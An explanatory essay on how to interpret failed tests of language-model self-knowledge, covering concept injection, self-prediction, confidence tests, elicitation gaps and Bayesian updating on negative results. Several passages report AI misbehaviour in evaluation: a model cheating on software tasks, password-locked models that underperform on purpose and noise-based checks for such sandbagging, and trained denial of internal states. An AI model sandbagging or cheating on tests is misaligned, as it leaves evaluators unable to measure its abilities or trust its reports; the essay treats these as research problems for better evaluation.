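# How to read failed tests of AI self-knowledge when newer models pass them

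## What self-knowledge tests ask of a language model

A language model's self-knowledge is the accurate information it has about its own behaviour, abilities, tendencies or internal states. Researchers test for it by asking a model to predict its own answers, judge how likely it is to be right, or report on what is happening inside it, and then checking the result. Self-knowledge would be useful because developers can try out a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet in use. A model that could reliably describe its own behaviour in the others would fill part of that gap.

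Newer models have passed some of the self-knowledge tests that older models failed. The newer model may have an ability that the older one lacked, or the older one may have had it too and the test missed it. The scores alone cannot settle which, but a result in *Latent Introspection* is a good reason to take the second explanation seriously. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen-32B, a model with public weights, could tell that they had tampered with its internal processing. Its detection rate was 0.3%. When they added a document to the prompt arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. Both scores came from the same model, without retraining, but they would have looked like evidence of a new ability if they had come from an older model and its successor.

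### The parts of a model that the tests touch

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It writes by picking tokens according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability that the next token is "B" is also a rough measure of how confident the model is in answer B.

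The model computes those probabilities from the input through many layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. When researchers write about a model's "internal states", they usually mean its activations.

A base model is the product of the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It will continue almost any document in almost any voice. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Post-training also shapes how the assistant talks about itself. This makes self-knowledge harder to test, because a sentence such as "I cannot observe my own processing" may be evidence about the model or just a phrase it learned.

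### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is self-prediction. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a fragment to complete, such as "Early in 1931, the", and recorded its continuation, "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its answer would be if it were given that fragment. The correct reply is "i". They asked for a property of the answer because a model could produce the answer itself by ignoring the hypothetical and completing the fragment. They also barred the model from writing out any reasoning first, so it had to identify the second letter of a word it had not yet produced. Models did poorly without special training.

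Another approach tests whether a model acts on its confidence, rather than what it writes about itself. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports because models have absorbed so much human writing about inner life that they can produce convincing introspective prose from memory. He adapted a method psychologists have long used to study animals' metacognition, the monitoring and use of one's own mental states, by letting them skip trials they are unsure of. In his version, the Delegate Game, the model sees a hard question and either answers it or hands it to a teammate whose record it has already seen, aiming for the highest total team score. Ackerman had put every question to the model beforehand, so he knew which ones it tended to get wrong. A model that uses some internal signal of confidence should hand over more of those. It might also hand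 over questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman statistically removed the influence of features such as topic and question length.

Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a change made to its internal activations. Lindsey (2026) developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey first recorded the activations just before the model replied to a prompt of the form "Tell me about" some word, then subtracted the average over many other words. The resulting vector *v* roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey replaced the activations *h* at one layer with *h* + *s·v*, where *s* is the strength of the injection; on control trials, nothing was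 added. A second model graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought, identify the right concept, and report the detection before mentioning the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "ocean" could infer the injected concept from its own text. The model usually fails to report a weak injection, and a very strong one makes its output incoherent. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials.

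In the last kind of test, the model describes its own traits or abilities. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back, in each subject, with the model's own estimates. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, estimated its rate at 0% in every subject. Models can also get facts that look much simpler wrong. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally supply the answer. They identified the right family, but not their version or their tier within it. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Claude Haiku 5.5 also gave similar estimates of their own scores on a general index of ability.

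These tests measure more than one faculty, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that does well on one to do well on the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most philosophers of mind doubt that people can introspect their character traits directly. People may learn that they are stubborn by watching their own behavior, much as their friends do. Likewise, a model that misjudges its tendency to cave under pressure may still be able to report an injected concept.

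### Introspection and privileged access

Only some self-knowledge comes from introspection. Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state to count as introspection, including accuracy, grounding and internality. Grounding requires that the description causally depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because it learned the phrase in training and would repeat it without inspecting its architecture. Internality requires that the model not rely on reading its own output. A model that works out from its own strange replies that a user has manipulated it fails this criterion, and an outsider could make the same inference.

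Lindsey's remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to have registered a fact about its internal state before it reports that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation leads it to finish with "love". The report is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model need not have registered anything about that state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question about whether there is an injected thought at all, because a tendency to say "ocean" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey concedes that this evidence is indirect and that the experiments do not identify such a representation.

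Much of the literature uses another standard, privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer could not learn from the same data. To test for it, Binder and colleagues trained a model M1 on examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model M2 on the same examples, and had both predict M1's behaviour on new questions. If the examples contained everything there was to know about M1, the more capable model should predict more accurately. With Llama 3 70B as M1 and the generally stronger GPT-4o as M2, M1 outperformed M2 by 17% in accuracy.

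Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, use an example to explain why a test of introspection needs an outside observer for comparison. An experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature, wakes him and shows him the reading. He can now report correctly whether he has a fever, but nobody would call that introspection. Song and colleagues therefore define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They applied this standard by asking models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when told to write a "crazy" sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, largely regardless of the actual setting. They judged their own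 setting no better than other models did from the same text.

A result can meet one of the two standards and not the other. Lindsey would call what Binder and colleagues found self-modelling, since it concerns facts about behaviour and not a current internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough, because everything a model does draws on its hidden states, including tasks nobody would call introspective.

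### Elicitation and false alarms

Elicitation is the prompting, training or other work that gets a model to show an ability it may have. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as improving prompts, giving the model tools, and generating several answers and keeping the best. It cites research in which elicitation produced gains comparable to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and its performance under better elicitation. For Qwen-32B, on the prompts above, the gap was nearly 40 percentage points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

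Elicitation can also mislead in the other direction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, warns that elicitation can overfit, and recommends tuning prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. Self-knowledge tests have a further problem, because an encouraging prompt can easily make a model more willing to answer "yes, I notice something", whether or not there is anything to notice. This is less of a problem with a hard physics question, where encouragement will not usually give the model the answer.

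Hence the need for two numbers. The true positive rate is how often a model reports a state that is there, and the false positive rate is how often it reports one that is not. Take 100 trials with an injection and 100 without:

| Hypothetical model | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |

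Model A has a high true positive rate, but its answers are worthless because it is equally likely to say "yes" whether or not there was an injection. Model B misses most injections, but in these trials every "yes" was right. Lindsey summarises performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Model C has the same difference as B, yet two in five of its "yes" answers are false alarms, so the difference alone is not quite enough to judge a model's answers either. In Lindsey's experiments, the production Claude models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, though a model with a true false positive rate of 3% would still do this about one time in twenty. The base models had fairly high false positive rates, and none achieved a difference above zero.

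Asking a model to name the concept adds a check, because a model merely inclined to say "yes" still has to guess the word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information Qwen-32B's answers gave about which of nine concepts they had injected. With better prompting, this rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model did much better than guessing but was still far from reliable.

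Confidence tests need a similar distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, from sensitivity, which is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity.

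### Three results that researchers call failure

Sometimes "the model failed" means that its score was no different from chance, which depends on the test. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is 80% accurate, and Binder and colleagues count anything that does not beat that kind of guess as a failure. A chance-level score is uninformative when there was hardly anything about itself for the model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behaviour on a test that is not shared with other models as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for which exam subjects a model finds hard. It reached about 0.97 on some tests of whether AI agents follow policy, so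 a failure on those tests means much more.

In other cases the effect is real but weak. Many of the models in Ackerman's Delegate Game were more likely to hand over questions they would have got wrong, by more than chance would explain. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions, after removing surface cues, was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in their choices. That is a pass if the question is whether the ability exists at all, but a failure for someone who wants to rely on the model's judgement of when to ask for help.

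A model can also fail a test by refusing to answer or by denying what it has detected. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen-32B answered that nothing had been injected. But when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues examined it with a logit lens, which converts the activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities, they found clear signals of detection that faded in the last few layers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected pain states, describes related research that traced such behaviour to a circuit that produces "no" by default unless evidence of an injection suppresses it. The default emerges during preference optimisation, a form of post-training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

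Denial is easy to mistake for ignorance in a table of results. Blandfort and Pawar score a constant prediction, such as Llama's 0%, as zero correlation, the same as a random one. But a denial doesn't show that the model has the knowledge either. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to compare two situations instead of stating a rate, the average correlation with actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.22. Questions about AI agents in general also did better than direct self-report, so they suspect that the recovered signal was about AI assistants in general. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of concept-injection results, looking for denials that stem from how models conceive of themselves as AIs, and called the overall picture "fairly messy". The International Network's guide recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs, since subtle refusals may not be visible in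 the averages.

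## How much a failed test should change one's mind

A failed test counts against an ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. The probability that such a model passes is the test's sensitivity. A test with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses the ability in one out of ten models that have it, while a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 misses it in seven out of ten.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change. Call the probability of the ability before the test *p* and the sensitivity *s*, and assume for now that a model without the ability never passes. A model can fail because it has the ability and the test missed it, which has probability (1 − *s*)*p*, or because it lacks the ability, which has probability 1 − *p*. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is therefore:

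(1 − *s*)*p* / ((1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *p*))

Someone who starts at 50% should drop to about 9% after a failure on a test with *s* = 0.9, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.09. With *s* = 0.3 they should drop only to about 41%, since 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41. The starting point matters a lot too:

| Probability before the test | After a failure, *s* = 0.3 | After a failure, *s* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
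| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

Two people can reason correctly from the same failed test and still disagree, because they started with different beliefs. After a model fails a very good test, someone who was 90% sure it had the ability should think it about as likely as not, while someone who was 10% sure should almost rule it out.

The assumption that a model without the ability never passes is often wrong. If such a model passes with probability *f*, the last term of the formula becomes (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*). This *f* differs from the false positive rate on single trials, though a test that ignores false alarms on single trials will pass models that lack the ability. With *p* = 0.5, *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.2, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 47%, and a later pass no longer proves that a model has it.

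*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a concept-injection test with this problem. Its experimenters injected concepts and then asked factual questions whose answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection pushed the model towards "yes" on these questions by almost exactly as much as on the question about injections, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. A model with no introspective ability could therefore have passed the original test just because the injection made it more likely to answer "yes".

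Models can pass tests of practical ability by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR scored cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either number robust.

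### Why many similar prompts are not many tests

Each independent failure multiplies the odds of the ability by 1 − *s*. Starting from 50%, two independent failures at *s* = 0.3 lower the probability to about 33%, and it takes seven to get below 10%. But if any flaw that prevents the first test from detecting the ability also affects the second, the second failure is certain after the first, and the probability stays at 41%, its value after one failure.

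Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of the models with some ability have also learned to deny having it, whatever direct question they are asked. In the other half, each direct question detects the ability 60% of the time. One question then has a sensitivity of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as before. After two failures, the probability that a model has the ability is 37%. After a thousand, it is still 33%, because direct questions never detect the ability in models that deny it. Failures on just two independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.3, would also lower the probability to about 33%.

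Fifty paraphrases of "do you notice anything unusual?" are closer to one test than to fifty, because they can all fail for the same reason. Evaluators learn more from a second test that could not fail for that reason, such as one that measures the model's confidence instead of relying on its words.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, for example, Ferrara (2026) altered part of a model's internal computation, or ran a sham trial that altered nothing, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models, no model answered better than chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. But it was markedly less confident in that answer after a real alteration, which collecting more yes-or-no answers would not have revealed. When a random altered trial was paired with a random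 sham trial, confidence was lower on the altered one 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Repeating a test adds little when the model's answers are already stable. When Blandfort and Pawar compared one half of a model's answers about itself with the other half, the correlation was between 0.8 and 0.95, so asking again would mostly have measured the same answer more precisely. Separate papers can also share a flaw. If ten papers all used a plain prompt and no tools, their failures should not count as ten independent failures. *Frontier Lag* describes a "publication elicitation gap", in which weak elicitation carries over into the academic literature, and lists reporting practices and access to models among the things that may affect it.

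### What more trials can establish

More trials reduce sampling error. If a model succeeds in none of 50 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate *r* at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)^50 = 0.05 gives about 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound and gives 6%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model reported no injections in 30 control trials and a Llama model reported none in 50. Their actual false alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%, respectively.

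The bound applies only to the prompt and settings used in the trials. Adding one document to the prompt sharply raised Qwen-32B's detection rate, and no number of extra trials with the original prompt would have given any sign of that.

Ferrara's study has a very tight bound of this kind. "No significant difference from chance" could just mean too few trials, so Ferrara ran an equivalence test to limit how large the effect could be given the data. On the ranking measure described above, the models' advantage over chance across 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials was below 0.15 percentage points, which is practically zero for those questions and alterations.

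A bound can cover more if evaluators sample prompts as well as trials. The US standards agency NIST recommends statistical models that split the variation in scores into its sources, and has applied them to 22 models on three benchmarks. An evaluator with twenty really different prompts could treat the prompt as one of those sources and estimate how the model would do on other prompts of the same sort. The estimate would still not cover kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

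### Estimating a test's sensitivity

The formula needs a value for *s*, which cannot come from the failed test itself. The most direct way to get one is to run the test on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report the kind of alteration used in the study, then tested it the same way on alterations it had not seen in training. It got all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials right. So the alterations were strong enough for a model to report, and the scoring could detect a correct report.

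Ferrara also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to tell altered trials from sham ones. It classified 95.8% of new trials correctly in one of the failing models and 75% in another, where guessing would get 50%. The activations therefore contained information about the alteration that was missing from the models' answers.

This means *s* must be close to 1 for a model whose ability resembles the control's, which is strong and which the control has practised putting into words. It could be much lower for a weak ability, or for one that the model has learned not to talk about. The control is also only one model, however many trials it passes. A better estimate would use several control models with the ability at different strengths, some of them also trained to deny it. The test's sensitivity at each strength would be the share of those models it detected.

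Such controls have to be realistic. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known property. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says that it should show the target behaviour reliably and stay about as capable as the model it stands in for. Several earlier projects reported how often the behaviour appeared but not whether the model had kept its general chat ability. If fine-tuning has turned a model into little more than an injection detector, its perfect score is weak evidence that the test would catch a modest ability in an ordinary assistant.

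Another control is to hide a known ability and see whether evaluators can find it. Researchers train a "password-locked" model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, and evaluators then try to recover the ability without the password. The share of locked models they unlock estimates how sensitive their whole procedure is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovers the locked ability. It also describes a check for deliberate underperformance, in which evaluators add increasing amounts of random noise to the model. A model performing at its full ability gets steadily worse, while one that is underperforming on purpose sometimes improves, probably because the noise disrupts whatever holds it back. This improvement may be weaker on harder tasks, so a model that doesn't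 improve could still be underperforming on purpose.

Evaluators can also look at how much extra effort raised earlier scores. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 agentic tasks, such as building a small web server. The base model succeeded on 5% of them. After OpenAI's post-training, the success rate was 30%. METR's own work on prompts, tools and choosing between candidate actions brought it to 38%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

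If 38% was everything GPT-4 could do, the test of the base model found about 13% of it (5/38), and the test after post-training found about 79% (30/38). These figures are rough. METR expected that substantial further gains were possible, which would make both figures too high. Post-training may also have taught the model some of what it could do afterwards, in which case the base model's failures were partly genuine and the 13% is too low. But the two figures are so far apart that a failure by a competently post-trained model should count for much more than a failure by a base model, at least on tasks like these. Poor set-ups can also lower scores. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

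Self-knowledge tests need their own track record, separate from that of tool-use tests. Post-training makes models better at using tools, but it also teaches them what to say about themselves, so there is no reason to assume that it makes self-knowledge tests more sensitive.

### What evaluators recommend

Published guidelines are mostly meant to raise sensitivity and let others check the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a protocol for elicitation experiments that tells researchers to set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material from leaking into the tuning. They should find and fix egregious failures, then try every prompting technique that might help, including letting the model reason in writing. AISI's researchers also report negative results alongside positive ones, so anyone estimating *s* can see what did not work.

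The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the newest such guide in July 2026. It builds on NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* and gives rough numbers for keeping tuning questions separate from final ones. Evaluators should explore by hand with two to five questions, tune prompts and settings on roughly 70–80% of the rest, and keep the remainder for the final score. They should also record every setting they tried and why they dropped it. The guide mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave, so it only partly fits a test that compares a model's account of its tendencies with its actual tendencies.

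METR's 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation are now mostly of historical interest, but their way of sorting failures is still useful. METR called a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training, a better tool or a bug fix would remove it on nearly any task. Refusals are an example, including mistaken claims of inability, such as a model saying it can't use the internet. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and a "tradeoff" has an easy fix that could cause problems on other tasks. METR told evaluators to fix spurious failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. They could count real failures against the model after an honest attempt to fix them on practice tasks.

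Under METR's guidelines, a bad result on a confidence test would count as a real failure, because METR lists poor calibration as one. A model's flat statement that "I have no access to my internal states" looks more like a spurious failure. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

METR's later evaluations relied more on what developers could tell it. METR reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that a new "assurance checklist", which OpenAI filled in for GPT-5, made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That November, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements,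 but it looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Two alternative agent programs appeared to do worse than its own. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimated task length from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a change well within the uncertainty. METR's current recommendations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, concentrate on evidence from inside the developer, such as records of incidents, so the International Network's guide is the closer successor to the 2024 guidelines.

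In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. Adequate elicitation is one of those assumptions. They argue that if a developer cannot justify it, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. In terms of the formula, the developer would have to give a value of *s* and say where it came from. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might manage this for misuse, where evaluators can have better access to the model than the public does. They see no current way to do it for what a model could do on its own.

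*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the related question of when evaluators can treat the best score they obtained as an upper limit. If the concern is what people might get a model to do, the limit holds as long as the testers are at least as skilled and well resourced as those people. If the concern is that the model itself underperforms, fine-tuning gives a limit only if the model also underperforms on the training examples, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour. Fine-tuning can't give this limit when people can neither demonstrate a better answer nor recognise one.

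### Why self-knowledge is a hard case

People often can't recognise a better answer when the question is about a model's inner workings. Experimenters can check the answers in concept injection, because they put the concept there, and in self-prediction, because they can run the model and see what it does. But if a model is asked why it chose one answer over another, or whether it has some lasting preference, there may be no known correct answer to compare its reply with. Without one, evaluators can't tell a failure from a success, build a positive control or fine-tune the model towards correct answers.

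*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) offers a partial workaround for this. It trained models on a decision task but never to describe their preferences, and some described them faithfully anyway. In those models, the preference was represented internally in the same place as the apparent machinery for reporting it. A researcher could therefore look for a shared cause behind a report and a behaviour without knowing whether the report is true. So far the method has worked only on simple preferences in one family of models, and it distinguishes groups of models, not individual ones.

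If a model has been trained to deny having inner states, that one habit can make every direct question less likely to detect self-knowledge. The usual fixes are also risky. Training the model not to say "I notice nothing" can, like an encouraging prompt, simply teach it to say "I notice something". METR's guidelines allowed evaluators to count spurious failures as successes, but evaluators can't count a denial this way because it contains no report to check. The guidelines also treated failures caused by a lack of key facts about the model as spurious, and fixable by adding those facts to the prompt, but in a test of self-knowledge that could give away the answer.

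### When "the elicitation was too weak" is a fair excuse

A determined believer can explain away any negative result, because there is always another prompt to try. This amounts to setting *s* to zero in the formula after seeing the failure. The probability of the ability then stays at *p*, so no test could count against it.

The worry is serious for self-knowledge, because "ability" can be defined very broadly. Singh and colleagues gave models a stricter introspection test that required them to distinguish tampering with their activations from tampering with their prompt. The models failed, but the researchers thought training could probably teach them to do it. If an ability that a model could acquire with enough training counts as one it already has, failing the test means almost nothing. Anyone who blames a failure on poor elicitation therefore has to say how much prompting or training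 they would allow before calling the ability absent.

They should also commit to a sensitivity before the test. Someone who gives *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1 is predicting a pass only 5% of the time, so a failure should barely change their mind. But if they confidently expected a pass, they can't fairly respond to a failure by saying the test was never likely to detect the ability.

People who excuse a failed test can make the excuse testable by naming the flaw and predicting what will happen when it is fixed. Suppose the person at 41% after one failure at *s* = 0.3 says that the model was just following a habit of denial, and that a better prompt would have an 80% chance of revealing the ability if it is there. If the model fails with that prompt too, their estimate should drop to about 12%. They can propose a third prompt, but they have to start from 12%.

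Having a different team do the retest helps. METR's 2024 guidelines asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggested having another team try. A record of such attempts would show how much weight to give, in general, to the excuse that a failed test missed an ability the model had. If second teams often turned failures into passes without more false alarms, evaluators should assume that first attempts have low sensitivity. If they rarely did, the excuse would deserve little weight.

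Some studies have already tested the excuse. Ferrara's positive control answers the objection that the procedure was too blunt, and the probe answers the objection that there was nothing to report. A habit of speech may still keep the information out of the models' answers, and the shift in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence makes this more plausible for that model. Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of explanation for models' accounts of their own traits and found that models suppressed answers only in some cases, and that removing the suppression did not restore self-knowledge. This result should make evaluators less inclined to accept the excuse for those traits.

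How much to doubt a failed test also depends on why the ability matters. When evaluators test for a dangerous skill, it is prudent to suspect that a failure came from weak elicitation. A developer who wants to rely on a model's reports about itself would be prudent to assume that the model lacks the ability, because they can't use an ability that nobody has managed to elicit.

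## How wording and readout change the result

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used 24 different prompts to test whether Qwen-32B could detect the same kind of tampering. Its accuracy ranged from about 42% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%.

To make a vector for "cats", they compared the model's activations on "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything". They added the vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while the model read an opening message and a short fixed reply. They removed the vector before asking, in a second message, whether the model had detected anything. The injection could still affect the answer because a language model stores some intermediate results for each token in its KV cache and uses them to process later tokens. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not infer the injection from its own words.

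To measure detection, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues started the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probability that the next token was "yes", rather than collecting written answers. The detection rates of 0.3% and 39.9% are averages of that probability over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. With the plain prompt, the average was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An experimenter relying on written answers would need roughly 39,000 answers with an injection and 39,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For this reason, their post about the work, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, recommends that more researchers read probabilities.

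### Four descriptions and six documents

Each prompt combined one of four descriptions of the tampering with one of six backgrounds. The true description was that the researchers could inject concepts into the model's activations, and the false one was that they had fine-tuned its weights. The vague one was only that they could make a concept "more salient", and the poetic one was about concepts echoing. One background was blank. The others were a document explaining how a model can access its earlier states, meaningless Latin filler of the same length, a poetic text about attention, a cheerful text about growing vegetables, and a history of introspection in human psychology.

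Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so a model that always answers "no" gets 50%. With the true description and no document, Qwen-32B got 50.1%. The document on AI introspection raised accuracy to 69.6%, and no other document raised it above 57%. With the false description, the same document brought accuracy to 84%, so the model did not need a correct account of what the researchers had done.

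With the vague description, accuracy was 68% without any document and highest, at 84%, with the Latin filler, which had made little difference under the true and false descriptions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. Mentioning a model's internals may trigger a denial learned in post-training, which would fit the finding in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that standard tests bring out less of this ability than models have. Or "what stands out right now" may be easier for a model to represent than "what someone did to my activations".

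Small details mattered too. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Pearson-Vogel's first report on these experiments, describes a mistake made while debugging. One sentence of the prompt said that the injection affected only the text between two brackets, when it affected the whole opening exchange. With the "cat" vector injected, the wrong sentence lowered the probability of "yes" from 53% to 22%, and with no injection it raised it from 0.8% to 3.3%.

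### Whether the model is just more inclined to say "yes"

An encouraging document might only make the model more willing to agree. We can check this by comparing how much an injection changes the odds of "yes" (the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no") with and without the document. Without it, an injection multiplied the odds by about 1.5. The document raised the probability of "yes" before injection from 0.2% to 0.8%. If that were its only effect, an injection would have raised the probability to about 1.2%. It rose to 39.9%, so with the document, the injection multiplied the odds by about 80.

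The remaining possibility is that the injection itself pushes every answer towards "yes", as *Detecting the Disturbance* found in a smaller Llama model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this with questions whose answer is clearly "no" or clearly "yes", and under the true description the answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same push changes the probability much less when the model is nearly certain. Multiplying the odds of "yes" by 1.5 raises its probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 0.2% to 0.3%. *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models, traces the shifts in their answers to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before the injection, and recommends comparing shifts on a scale that accounts for this.

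vgel's figures allow a rough comparison of that kind. With the helpful document, the "cat" vector multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 150 on the question about injections and by about 5 on questions whose answer is "no". The second number comes from heavily rounded probabilities, so it could be 3 or 11. There was some general push towards "yes", but it was much too small to explain the result.

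The push is a bigger problem on questions the model is unsure about. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included four control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't). An injection moved the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts it moved them more than it moved the answer about the injection. So a rise in "yes" under those prompts is poor evidence of detection. But with the true description and the helpful document, the answer about the injection moved by 39.1 points, more than any of the controls.

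Two other controls support a more specific effect. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the real ones. The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, reordered each time, so a tendency to say "yes" would not help. Under the best prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was injected, and "death" 89% of the time. It never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected.

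### Reading the answer before the last layer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens at layer 62, rather than the model's final output, to read which items the model chose from the list. The gain from 0.61 to 1.05 bits under better prompting was also measured at that layer.

The logit lens works by ending the computation early. After the last layer, a model turns its activations at the current token into a prediction in three steps. It rescales them to a standard size, multiplies them by a matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by their sum. The logit lens applies the same steps to the activations *r* after an earlier layer ℓ:

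P(ℓ) = softmax(*W* · LayerNorm(*r*(ℓ)))

LayerNorm rescales, and softmax converts to probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would have predicted if layer ℓ had been its last. At each layer, the researchers added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, and compared trials with and without an injection.

The injection ended at layer 42, but the two kinds of trial did not separate until about layer 48. The gap was widest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% with the helpful document. The gap then shrank sharply over the last two or three layers. It rose and fell in the same way across prompts, but with the plain prompt, so little of it was left at the end that written answers would not have shown it.

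The logit lens needs a control as much as the written answer does. In vgel's first report, "yes" also rose somewhat in the later layers without an injection, so only the difference between trials with and without injection counts as detection. vgel also warns that the lens can mislead, because training fits *W* to the activations after the last layer and earlier layers may encode information differently.

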